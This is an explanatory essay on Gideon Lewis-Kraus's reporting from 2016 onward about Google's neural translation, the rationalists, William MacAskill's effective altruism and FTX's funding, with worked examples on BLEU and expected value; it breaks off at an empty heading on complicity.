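# Gideon Lewis-Kraus's reporting on artificial intelligence and effective altruism, 2016–2026

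## Lewis-Kraus and Google's turn to neural networks, 2016

Gideon Lewis-Kraus is an American journalist who joined The New Yorker as a staff writer in 2020. Since 2016 he has written long articles about artificial intelligence and the people who build it, fear it, or fund those who fear it. He came to AI from literary journalism. After Stanford he wrote criticism and reporting for Harper's, Wired and later the New York Times Magazine, edited the philosopher Richard Rorty's *Philosophy as Cultural Politics*, and published a memoir about pilgrimage, *A Sense of Direction* (2012).

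*The Restless Wanderings of Gideon Lewis-Kraus*, in Interview magazine, called his early pieces on subjects such as the Frankfurt book fair and the annual conference of literature professors "canny and biting". He seems to have distrusted the habit. He told the podcast Longform that he can "very easily be dismissive, or even contemptuous", and that reporting helps him work through this and become more sympathetic, especially when a story turns out better than expected. He takes this approach in most of his articles on AI, spending months with a closed group and trying to see what its members see. The danger is that a reporter trying to sympathize with a group ends up repeating its own account of itself.

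Lewis-Kraus's later articles use several terms that need defining. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many of its members hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. That view leads them to worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. The rationalists are an online and Bay Area community devoted to better reasoning that worried early about advanced AI. Lewis-Kraus's first long article on AI names neither movement, but it includes one of their favorite thought experiments.

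### Three stories about one product

In *The Great A.I. Awakening*, published in the New York Times Magazine in December 2016, Lewis-Kraus describes how Google rebuilt its translation service around a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. He tells three overlapping stories: nine months of work on Google Translate, five years of the research group Google Brain, and seven decades of an idea that most computer scientists had dismissed.

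Lewis-Kraus's 2016 article starts with two rival approaches to AI. From the 1950s, most researchers wanted to write down the rules of reasoning and enough facts about the world for a computer to apply them. This worked for chess but failed for language, where such a program might turn "minister of agriculture" into "priest of farming". The other approach was to imitate the brain with simple artificial neurons whose connections changed with experience. An early attempt, the Perceptron of the late 1950s, drew exaggerated publicity, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and a colleague then proved that a network with a single layer of neurons could never solve certain easy problems. Geoffrey Hinton, a British researcher working in Toronto, held that a network with several layers could. The difficulty was working out which of its many connections to change when it got an answer wrong. Hinton and others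 revived a method for passing the error back through the layers, but for decades they lacked the data and computing power to show what it could do.

Lewis-Kraus compares training to an election in which neurons vote on whether a photograph shows a cat, and those that voted correctly count for more next time. The analogy is good but loose. The training procedure calculates how a tiny change in each connection would alter the error, adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this millions of times.

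Google supplied the missing resources. Jeff Dean, one of its most admired engineers, joined Andrew Ng in 2011 on the project that became Google Brain, and soon suggested that they bring in Greg Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience. The group made its name with the "cat paper", whose lead author was Quoc Le. Le's network, with more than a billion connections, took in unlabeled stills from YouTube, threw away part of each image and tried to rebuild the original from what it had kept. To do this well it had to keep what mattered, and one of the patterns it settled on was a cat's face. (Another looked like a cross between an ottoman and a goat.)

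The nine-month story begins in February 2016, when Dean and Corrado cornered Macduff Hughes, the head of Translate, at a company retreat. Hughes guessed that a neural replacement would take three years. Dean said they could do it by the end of the year. In mid-March, after a first comparison of the two systems, Hughes stopped all work on the old one. The remaining problem was mostly speed. In February, the new program had needed ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. The team solved this with chips Google had designed for neural networks, which do arithmetic less precisely but much faster. Chinese-to-English went live for a tenth of users in September, and a batch of major languages followed in November.

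Lewis-Kraus saw much of this himself. He began visiting Brain's offices in June, interviewed Hinton in Toronto and Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai in California, was with Hughes a minute before the September release, and attended both the staff party and the London launch. The scenes from February to May predate his visits, so he must have reconstructed them from the memories of people whose project had succeeded. Nearly everyone he interviews works for Google. The two serious skeptics in the piece, John Searle and Noam Chomsky, appear only through things they had said elsewhere.

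### How the new translator worked

The old method, phrase-based translation, cut a sentence into fragments, looked up each one in a table of statistically likely equivalents, and then rearranged and adjusted the results. Lewis-Kraus writes that such a system kept no memory of one phrase when it moved to the next. That slightly overstates the problem, because phrase-based systems also scored how naturally neighboring words ran together, though only over short stretches. As an example, he describes how Jun Rekimoto, a professor in Tokyo, translated the opening of Hemingway's "The Snows of Kilimanjaro" into Japanese and ran it back through Google Translate. The old system's version of the line about the leopard included "Whether the leopard had what the demand at that altitude". The new system produced "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude."

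The neural system starts by turning words into lists of numbers, known as word embeddings. Training moves these lists about until words that people use in similar ways have similar numbers. Lewis-Kraus puts the useful length at around a thousand numbers per word, and reports that some directions in this space match human categories such as gender. Two invented numbers per word are enough to show how. Let the first stand for royalty and the second for maleness:

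- king = (0.95, 0.90) and queen = (0.93, 0.12), so king − queen = (0.02, 0.78)
- man = (0.10, 0.88) and woman = (0.09, 0.08), so man − woman = (0.01, 0.80)

The two differences are nearly equal, so king − man + woman is (0.94, 0.10), very close to queen. Lewis-Kraus writes that the two subtractions give "the same numerical result", but in real systems the match is approximate and the individual numbers rarely have clear labels. The systems learn the relation from how people use the words, without anyone programming it in.

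The rest of the machinery appears in Google's own technical account, by Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. One network, the encoder, reads the source sentence and produces a list of numbers for each word that also reflects the words around it. A second network, the decoder, writes the translation one piece at a time. If X is the source sentence and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the successive pieces of the translation Y, the model computes

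P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) × …

Each new piece therefore depends on the whole source sentence and on everything the decoder has written so far, which the phrase table could not offer. A third component, attention, connects the encoder and decoder. Before each piece, the system gives every position in the source a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes the decoder the weighted average of the encoder's outputs. Attention helps with long sentences; Le's 2014 prototype had struggled beyond about seven words. The system handles rare words by splitting them into common fragments, so that "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud".

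### Seven points and 0.4

The first comparison of the two systems, about a month after the retreat, used English and French. Hughes had advised against this pair because the old system already handled it too well for any improvement to show. Lewis-Kraus reports that the neural system scored seven points higher on BLEU, the standard automatic measure, where a gain of one point was considered very good and two outstanding. Human raters, scoring sentences from zero to six, rated it an average of 0.4 points higher than the old system, roughly as much as the old system had improved in its whole lifetime.

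BLEU measures how much a machine translation overlaps with human translations. It calculates the share of single words in the output that also occur in a reference translation, then does the same for two-word, three-word and four-word runs. It multiplies the four fractions, takes the fourth root, and lowers the score if the output is too short. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine writes "the cat lay on the mat". The fractions are 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 and 0/3, so the score is zero even though only one word differs. Researchers therefore compute BLEU over a large set of sentences, but the score still depends more on matching words than on preserved meaning.

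Google's paper does not report the seven-point gain over the old technology. On a public English–French test, Wu and colleagues list a phrase-based system at 37.0, their single neural model at 38.95, and a combination of eight refined models at 41.16, so the neural systems lead by two to four points. They do claim an improvement of 7.5 points, but over an earlier neural system. Lewis-Kraus also puts the best English–French scores of the time in the high 20s, far below the public 37.0. The most likely explanation is that the March test used Google's internal data. BLEU scores from different texts are not comparable, so in that case both sets of figures could be right. Even so, seven points is too large as a general measure of the gap between the two technologies.

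The human ratings agree much better. Google's raters scored 500 sentences for each language pair:

| Direction | Neural system's rating | Gain over phrase-based | Still short of human translator by | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 5.43 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.34 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 83% |
| English to French | 5.30 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 5.19 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 63% |
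| Chinese to English | 4.26 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.59 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 58% |

The gains average 0.44, close to Lewis-Kraus's 0.4. The last column is also the source of Google's widely repeated claim of 60 percent fewer translation errors. That percentage is the share of the gap between the old system's rating and the human translator's rating that the new system closed, not a count of errors. The test used short, isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, and Wu and colleagues left longer and harder passages to future work. Mike Schuster, who led the project, complained to Lewis-Kraus about a headline that called the output indistinguishable from human work. He described it as much better than before but not as good as people.

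### Paper clips and biased data

While explaining neural networks, Lewis-Kraus tries to calm fears about AI. Many of these fears, he writes, rest on the idea that the programs vacuum up knowledge "like a sociopathic prodigy in a library", and that one built to make paper clips might someday treat humans "like ants or lettuce". "This just isn't how they work", he replies. He writes that they only search information for patterns, and that "for the moment, at least", the greatest danger is that people feed them biased data. For example, if someone has labeled a photograph of a man and a woman in suits "woman with her boss", the network will apply that assumption to later pictures. A program that judges loan applicants by their criminal records will reproduce any unfairness in the convictions.

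This was an accurate description of Google Translate, which takes in a sentence, returns a sentence and stops. But it doesn't answer the paper-clip argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that pursues a single goal very competently and destroys people because its goal gives them no weight. The argument requires a system that selects actions to reach a goal, and a goal that leaves out something people care about. It doesn't depend on malice, a large store of knowledge, or whether the system works by pattern-matching.

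Google's own paper contains a small, harmless example of the second ingredient. The engineers tried training their model further to raise its BLEU score directly. On the public English–French test, the score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. Wu and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including a small sample and a mismatch between BLEU and real quality. They left the extra training out of the system they tested on Google's own data, an easy decision for a translation system whose output human raters could judge.

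The reassurance also fits poorly with the rest of the article. In the risk passage, the fact that networks only find patterns is a reason not to worry about them, but in the epilogue pattern-finding is enough to threaten doctors, lawyers and economists. The hedge "for the moment, at least" makes the sentence about bias defensible as a judgment on the products of 2016, but it doesn't make "this just isn't how they work" defensible. Hinton, the closest the article has to a hero, later warned publicly about the technology, and Chip Scanlan has described how The New Yorker came to profile him in 2023 under the title "Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built".

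### Knowing, doing and the radiologists

The epilogue takes up Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a cell and receives slips of Chinese writing. He follows an English rulebook to compose replies that no Chinese speaker can distinguish from a fluent speaker's. Searle held that the man plainly does not understand Chinese, and that a computer running a program likewise does not understand what it processes.

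The Google engineers thought this argument was irrelevant and did not try to refute it. Corrado told Lewis-Kraus that what counts is what a machine "does" and, more importantly, "what it doesn't do yet". This reflected a view that consciousness is a bundle of skills that emerged from many simple mechanisms, and that logic is no different in kind from catching a ball. Chomsky's opposing view is that even a perfect translation program would be a glorified weather forecast, because it would explain nothing about language. Lewis-Kraus leans toward the engineers. He concedes that a machine may find a tumor without being able to identify its cause, but asks whether the radiologist can.

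He also writes that anyone who agrees with Searle can draw a clear line between the human and the automated, and this runs two questions together. Searle grants the man in the room flawless performance. His argument, if it works, protects a claim about minds and protects nobody's job. The engineers' success, for its part, is no evidence against him. (Lewis-Kraus has since become less sure that any human domain is out of the machines' reach, as he said in Texas Public Radio's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026).)

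Lewis-Kraus's main example of a threatened job was radiology. He wrote that machines could already detect tumors in scans better than radiologists, and that medical diagnosis was among the fields most immediately at risk. Hinton was blunter that year, telling a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the United States has about 10 percent more active radiologists than in 2016, that their average pay has reached $571,000, and that employers cannot find enough of them. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only of image analysis.

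Deena Mousa went through the reasons in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in Works in Progress in 2025. By then, American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models, many of which beat doctors on benchmark tests. The models did worse in hospitals, and their accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that hadn't supplied the training data. Most models answered a single question about a single type of image. Malpractice insurers were writing policies that excluded diagnoses no physician had reviewed. In a 2012 study at three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. But as a reader pointed out beneath the essay, the remainder includes meals, teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists never perform, so the typical scan-reader is more exposed to automation than 36 percent implies.

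Demand has grown too. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 25 percent rise in caseloads between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI has made imaging cheaper and faster. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid also pay for a study only if a licensed physician does the final read. Radiologists can remain in demand even if machines read scans well, and Mousa's account of the machines' limits is already becoming outdated. Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, writes that some systems now draft preliminary interpretations or suggest diagnoses, and WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes "AI-native" practices that claim faster work and sometimes better diagnosis. Lewis-Kraus was roughly right about machines' ability to read scans, but he and Hinton wrongly assumed that automating this task would eliminate the radiologist's job.

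He gave no dates for the other occupations he listed, including truck drivers, inventory managers, financial advisers and real estate agents, so those predictions are hard to score. One prediction, added almost as an afterthought, has held up best. Once machines could learn from human speech, he wrote, "even the comfortable job of the programmer is threatened". In the interview for Texas Public Radio he discussed an engineer at Anthropic whose share of hand-written code had gone from 100 percent to zero in six months. Engineers there still had jobs, planning the software and supervising the AI that wrote it. That change took months, while radiology has had ten years to change, though Anthropic sells the AI and its staff are hardly typical.

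Lewis-Kraus thought jobs were a smaller part of the story than institution-building and "the consolidation of power", which he called the most important thing happening in Silicon Valley. He wrote that this was happening at a scale and speed probably without precedent. He pointed to Google's 13 data centers on four continents and to the contest for researchers among Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Baidu. The list left out OpenAI, then a year old, and predated Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which was worth about $350 billion by February 2026. The founders of both companies said they were acting because they did not trust others to build the technology safely, a worry the article covered in one paragraph.

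## The rationalists and William MacAskill's movement, 2020–2022

The people who worried most about advanced AI had been arguing about it on blogs for years. Lewis-Kraus wrote about them in July 2020, a little over two weeks after one of their favorite blogs, Slate Star Codex, went offline. Its author, a psychiatrist in California, wrote under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander later attributed the blog's popularity in the tech industry to its interest in scientific and technological progress, "especially artificial intelligence".

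### The blogger and the newspaper

Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, was preparing an article about the blog. In a farewell post, Alexander (2020) wrote that he expected a mostly positive piece, partly about the blog's early coverage of the coronavirus, but that the reporter had discovered his full name and meant to print it. So he deleted all 1,557 posts. He said exposure would damage his work with patients and invite more of the death threats he had already received.

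He gave a fuller and more candid account in *Still Alive*, the post that marked his return in January 2021. Years before, he had blogged under his real name. An interviewer for a psychiatry job found the blog and asked whether having one made him unprofessional, and he failed to get any training position that year. He also wanted patients to know little about him, because therapists are supposed to be blank slates. But he admitted that the death threats he had received were ordinary, that he could have found another job, and that anonymity mainly let him "feel safe and comfortable". His real objection was to having to prove harm at all, because he thought the newspaper should have to justify naming him.

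The Times would say only that it aimed to give readers all the accurate and relevant information it could. In *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, Jackson (2020) pointed out that the paper's strict anonymity rules were mostly written for sources who comment on other people's affairs, which made them a poor guide to whether to name the subject of a story. He also warned that Alexander's defenders were relying solely on Alexander's account of what the article would say.

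Eventually, 7,500 people signed *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, a petition that asked the Times only to leave out the name. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, signed early and talked of canceling his subscription. Other technology figures organized a refusal to give the paper interviews, and the investor Balaji Srinivasan, already a campaigner against the corporate press, sent Alexander advice on fighting journalists. *The Framers and the Framed*, an essay from early 2021, explains how a quarrel over a surname could grow so large. Srinivasan wanted opposition to naming a blogger to count as support for replacing the old East Coast institutions with West Coast ones, which is a separate question.

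Lewis-Kraus's article, "Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media", appeared on July 9. In passages quoted in a blog post headed *Gideon Lewis-Kraus*, he criticized the rationalists for abandoning their own standards. People with a "fixation with cognitive bias", he wrote, found a "darkly meaningful pattern" in a string of accidents. Metz's messages called the blog's readership "powerful" and "interesting", and they took even this as a sign that he might be planning something unflattering. Investors then made Alexander "a mascot and a martyr". Graham had once argued that it was dishonest to judge Silicon Valley by Juicero, a start-up notorious for its expensive juicing machine, and Lewis-Kraus noted that Graham and others judged "the media" the same way. When Alexander complained that certain publications did not understand the spirit of Silicon Valley, Lewis-Kraus recalled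 that a lawsuit funded by the investor Peter Thiel had hurt one of them, Deadspin.

Lewis-Kraus was easier on the Times. In *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, the economist David Friedman found the piece "perceptive, reasonably fair" and critical mostly of the overreaction in Silicon Valley. Lewis-Kraus did imply one rebuke to the newspaper by writing a long article about Alexander without printing his surname.

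Alexander's later account supports Lewis-Kraus on the central point. "Your conspiracy theories are false", he told his readers, explaining that one of them had suggested the blog as a good story to a reporter, who followed it up. He apologized for giving the Times less warning than he should have and for directing hundreds or thousands of emails at a single editor. But he also reported that once the blog was gone, the paper began interviewing people who hated him and asking them leading questions, so the suspicious readers were not entirely wrong.

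The article was well received by people who agreed on little else. De Marco (2020), in *Scooped*, described the blog's readers on Reddit as mostly positive and the technology site Hacker News as more mixed. The blogger who quoted the article at length enjoyed it as an exposure of a "victim complex" among the rich. *The Framers and the Framed* called it probably the best "neutral" piece on the affair, and reported that most of the blog's readers disagreed with parts of it but accepted it as fair. The Times's own article, which included the surname, caused an outcry when it came out in February 2021. The essay argued that if the readers could take criticism from Lewis-Kraus, their complaints about Metz deserved a hearing. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because Lewis-Kraus had left out the surname, which was what most of them were angry about.

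### From malaria nets to the far future

In August 2022, days before the publication of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, The New Yorker published Lewis-Kraus's profile of MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher who had helped to found effective altruism. The profile was titled "The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism", and its subtitle said that the movement "set out to help the global poor" and that its followers now "fret about runaway A.I." According to the profile, as relayed in the blog post *Eccentric Effective Altruists* (2022), MacAskill read "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay on what rich people owe to strangers in need, as a Cambridge undergraduate, and it set him on a track of "rigorous and uncompromising moralism".

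For years the movement was best known for funding cheap mosquito nets. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* reports that the charity evaluator GiveWell directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication in 2021, which GiveWell estimates saved more than 36,000 lives. That works out to about $5,200 per life. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest established funder, had spent $260 million on the risks of advanced AI since its founding, and a growing number of effective altruists ranked such causes above nets.

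MacAskill's case for doing so starts from the claim, which few people reject, that future people count. Pain in the year 2300 will be as bad for whoever feels it as the same pain today. He adds that there may be a great many future people. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that extinction would cost "trillions upon trillions of lives". He also argues that people alive now can affect whether those lives happen and how well they go. They can make engineered pandemics, nuclear war or a hostile AI less likely, or prevent a dictatorship from using AI to make its ideology permanent. Anyone who accepts these claims has a strong reason to make the long-run future one of their top priorities.

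Many people feel that making people happy is good but that creating more happy people is neither good nor bad, a view philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. On that view, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but the trillions of people who would never exist lose nothing. Someone who holds it can still worry about a permanent dictatorship, since its victims will exist. MacAskill rejects neutrality and argues that a new life adds value if it goes well enough. Most of the case for treating extinction as especially bad depends on that premise.

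The size of the numbers then does much of the work. MacAskill told Cowen that an even chance of saving ten lives is better than saving one for certain. Its expected value, the probability multiplied by the payoff, is 0.5 × 10 = 5 lives, and over time a person who chose this way would save more people. The same arithmetic with larger, invented figures shows where it leads. At GiveWell's rate, $5.2 million saves 1,000 people. Suppose that the same money could instead lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and that ten trillion people would otherwise live in the future:

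1/1,000,000,000 × 10,000,000,000,000 = 10,000 expected lives

At a probability of one in a billion, spending on the future saves ten times as many expected lives as malaria nets. But nobody can measure a probability that small. If the true figure is one in a hundred billion, the expected number falls to 100, and the nets save ten times as many. Repetition doesn't help either. A donor can repeat an even bet until the results approach the average, but humanity has only one future, and the money will almost certainly change nothing.

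Cowen extended this reasoning to religion. A believer who gives one chance in a trillion to a God who could create infinite value gets an infinite expected value, so religion outweighs every other cause. MacAskill replied that he gets off "the train to crazy town" before that stop. Cowen thought this ad hoc, and asked why he didn't get off at stop 2 instead of stop 17. MacAskill answered that the number of lives offers no natural place to stop, since nothing changes in kind between a thousand and a million, but that expected value theory may go wrong when it trades tiny probabilities against enormous payoffs. This is a fair reply to Cowen, but it creates a problem for longtermists, because the calculation above makes exactly that sort of trade.

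Expected-value reasoning also runs into trouble when the odds are good. Cowen offered MacAskill a bet that would either double all the value in the world or destroy it. MacAskill wanted better odds than 51 to 49, so Cowen made it 90 to 10, played 200 times. Each round looks excellent because it multiplies the expected value by 1.8. After 200 rounds, the expected value has grown by a factor of 1.8²⁰⁰, about 10⁵¹, but the chance that anything survives is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. MacAskill did not claim to have a solution. He said every view in this area has implausible consequences, including the ones that reject his kind of reasoning.

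Longtermists can also argue that the danger is not remote. The profile put the chance of extinction in the next century at "about 1–6, or the odds of Russian roulette". Gavin Leech, a researcher in the movement who reviewed the profile, objected to this use of odds. Odds of 1 to 6 mean a chance of one in seven, while the chance in Russian roulette is one in six. If the figure is roughly right, the people now alive are reason enough to act, and the argument hardly needs the trillions who might live later. But both this estimate and any estimate of how much a given donation would reduce the risk are judgments.

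### How the movement read its profile

Leech called the profile a model of its type, "for good and ill but mostly good". He thought the movement had become powerful enough to deserve scrutiny, and praised Lewis-Kraus for engaging with its ideas and describing utilitarianism neutrally where many professional philosophers caricature it. He also liked how Lewis-Kraus handled the philosopher Bernard Williams's remark that a man who stops to calculate before saving his drowning wife has had "one thought too many". Lewis-Kraus wrote that most charities and governments allocate their resources with "perhaps one thought too few".

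Leech's remark that AI risk was "oddly underemphasised" was part of this praise. He meant that the subject is easy to mock and that Lewis-Kraus had mostly not done so. This was an advance on 2016, when Lewis-Kraus had dismissed the paper-clip machine in a few sentences. But his restraint also left the arguments about AI risk largely unexamined, even though the profile's subtitle asked whether the movement had "seen our threats clearly". Another reader in the movement objected to the profile's comparisons. By this reader's account, it likened fears of AI to a science-fiction film more than twenty years old and to an earlier generation's fear of overpopulation. The reader asked why Lewis-Kraus had not used the nuclear films of the Cold War, whose subject remained a real danger.

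Lewis-Kraus's best-known jab was that it seemed "convenient" for a group of moral philosophers and computer scientists to conclude that humanity's future depended on moral philosophers and computer scientists. Leech, exasperated, replied that people who warn about someone else's field get called cranks, while people who warn about their own get accused of grandiosity. He has a point, because those who know a technology best are often the first to see its dangers. Still, Timnit Gebru, herself an AI researcher, told MIT Technology Review that she found it "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good meant working on artificial general intelligence. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, told the magazine that a few funders with a particular ideology select, perhaps unconsciously, the ideas they already like. That explanation is a better objection than convenience alone,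 since it could be checked against the record of grants.

Dissidents in the movement had also told Lewis-Kraus that its leaders "would say anything in public to maximize impact". He found some of the rumors overstated, but he reported that a core group controlled the public message and had debated how to rank climate change below AI without sounding like "denialists or jerks". When MacAskill took him swimming in a frigid lake, Lewis-Kraus wondered whether this show of spontaneity was calculated. Leech thought the passage funny. He pointed out that Lewis-Kraus had raised no such doubt in his profile of the businessman Rothberg, who had obvious incentives of his own. "Mention consequentialism and suddenly everyone assumes you're a master at acting", Leech said. In his reading, Lewis-Kraus considered whether MacAskill was acting in bad faith and decided he was not.

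There was certainly a publicity campaign. Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, a hostile article in Salon, called marketing and brand management crucial to MacAskill and the movement, and Asterisk's *What We Owe The Future*, a friendlier review, observed that ads for the book were everywhere. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, found that the Centre for Effective Altruism advised members to consult it before giving interviews. Plenty of organizations do the same, and none of this shows that MacAskill was acting at the lake. The suspicion that he was is also almost impossible to refute, because any natural gesture can be read as calculated. If he was performing, he failed to win over at least one outsider, since *Eccentric Effective Altruists* found the MacAskill of the profile "rigidly self-programmed and doctrinaire".

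Leech complained mainly of "gossip and false balance". The profile named girlfriends and buildings and disclosed a dissident's gender, details he thought needless and in some cases risky. This is an awkward charge against a writer who had protected Alexander's surname two years earlier. Leech said less about false balance, though his irritation at the passages on convenience and on the lake suggests what he meant. He also mocked a comparison of the movement's rich donors to Friedrich Engels, who worked in a mill to support Marx. Leech noted that Engels helped run the mill and inherited a fifth of it, which made him the very "benevolent capitalist" Lewis-Kraus wanted donors to leave behind. Lewis-Kraus also suggested that thinking about the apocalypse was a comforting retreat from the day's bad news, which Leech called "literally backwards". Another reader agreed, having suffered from fear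 of AI and known people who left the movement because of it. Leech nonetheless judged Lewis-Kraus "as good as magazine writers get".

Most other readers within the movement were pleased and a little nervous. One feared that the ideas would lose precision as they reached a mass audience, and considered this careful profile close to the best case. Another thought that the portrait of MacAskill made personal sacrifice look like the whole of effective altruism, and that people tend to resent conspicuous do-gooders. (Asterisk considered MacAskill's views "eccentric — even within the movement he founded".) The reader who disliked the comparison with science fiction also thought that the profile oversimplified the case against spending on recruitment by leaving out the shortage of skilled people in many of the movement's main causes. Outside the movement, Adams (2022) complained on Oxford University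 Press's blog that journalists had "fawned over" MacAskill that summer, and linked to the profile as her example, even though it asks whether he is faking.

### Whether there was a turn

Critics have since attacked the subtitle's story of a movement that went from poverty to AI, which they think lets the movement off lightly. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argues that concern with advanced AI was there at the start, and concludes that longtermism "comes before not after EA". Nick Bostrom published a utilitarian case for protecting humanity's future in space in 2003, and Toby Ord, who founded the movement with MacAskill, was working with him by 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the central figure among the rationalists, used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 post, four years before Ord and MacAskill adopted it as a name. By 2009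 Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs.

The dates show that the ideas and the friendships were old, but not that the early campaign against poverty had another purpose, and Crary grants that effective altruism at first "wasn't AI-oriented". She had also given a different account not long before, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), where she called longtermism an "outgrowth" of effective altruism and its interest in existential risk a "dramatic shift".

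Gleiberman has stronger evidence. She spent four years reading what members wrote online and analyzed 4,836 texts. She treats Lewis-Kraus's profile as one example of how journalists present the movement. In 2012, the year the movement formally launched, MacAskill wrote approvingly that new members tended to arrive concerned about poverty or animals and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation". Gleiberman concludes that the movement emphasized poverty to the public and AI to its core members, and that it used the public message to recruit people to work on AI.

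Some members accept much of this. One responded to talk of a pivot by recalling that poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future were all major themes at the movement's first summit, in 2013. Another agreed that MacAskill was a longtermist by 2012, but could not remember his first book, *Doing Good Better*, discussing the subject, and thought critics were reacting to a change in how the movement presented itself. On this account, the leaders introduced the movement through their most accessible cause, as most campaigners do. They did not keep the rest secret. MacAskill wrote in 2019 that the public's understanding of effective altruism was "quite different" from that of people inside it, and the 2012 remark was on a public website.

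The forum post *EA is more than longtermism* argues that longtermism, the newer cause, never took over the whole movement, and GiveWell's $187 million for malaria in a single year supports this. *Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms of Effective Altruism*, a reply to her earlier work, accuses her of faulting the movement both for funding only what trials can measure and for funding longtermist projects that no trial could measure. But both complaints can be fair if they are aimed at different halves of the movement, and Gleiberman describes roughly this split.

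"Turn" therefore reasonably describes the change in what the founders told the public and where new money went, but not what they believed. Funding was changing fastest. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose influence already worried some of the people Lewis-Kraus interviewed, set up the FTX Future Fund in 2022 to pay for longtermist work, and by June it had made 262 grants and investments.

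## Bankman-Fried's money and the collapse of FTX, 2022–2023

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and persuaded him to try earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. Prospect, reviewing Michael Lewis's biography *Going Infinite*, explained the appeal by noting that a doctor in a poor country might save a hundred lives, while someone rich enough to pay a hundred doctors could save 10,000. Bankman-Fried went to work for Jane Street Capital, a Wall Street trading firm, and left in 2017 to start Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm.

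Alameda was an effective altruist project from the beginning, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). Bankman-Fried's co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the two planned to donate half the profits. The initial money came from donors in the movement. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether.

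Bankman-Fried started FTX in 2019 as an exchange where customers deposited money and traded cryptocurrencies. FTX should have kept their deposits separate from Alameda's funds, but Bankman-Fried let Alameda use billions of dollars of customers' money. FTX also issued its own digital token, and Alameda held a large number of these tokens. Such holdings can look far more valuable than they are. If a company creates 100 tokens and sells one for $10, the other 99 appear to be worth $990, but the price will collapse if the owner tries to sell them all. In November 2022, a leak revealed how much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTX's tokens. Traders rushed to sell the tokens, and customers asked for their deposits back. FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy on November 11. According to the trial judge, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister,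 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

### What the money paid for

The FTX Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in less than nine months, according to TIME. About $33 million went to three organizations connected to MacAskill: $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*, written just after the collapse, called the $160 million a pledge and questioned how much of it would be paid. The movement's other major donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given more than $440 million through Open Philanthropy.

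Much of the new money was for reducing existential risk from AI, engineered disease and nuclear war. A former Jane Street trader, reviewing Lewis's book for Asterisk, described how easy it was to get. In May 2022 the trader needed a job and bought a plane ticket to the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. Within two weeks of the trip, the trader had a position at a new nonprofit funded by FTX's foundation. The benefits of such work are so hard to measure that few could tell a good project from an indulgence, and people near the money had little reason to check. When FTX failed, dozens of projects lost money they had received or been promised.

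Some members had objected while the money was still coming in. According to The New Republic, Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had proposed reforms to the movement, told Lewis-Kraus for his August profile that Bankman-Fried had too much influence, and that members were expected to sit through his very long podcast interviews only "because he's the one with all the money". She was criticizing his unearned authority and did not suggest that he was stealing.

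### The question of complicity

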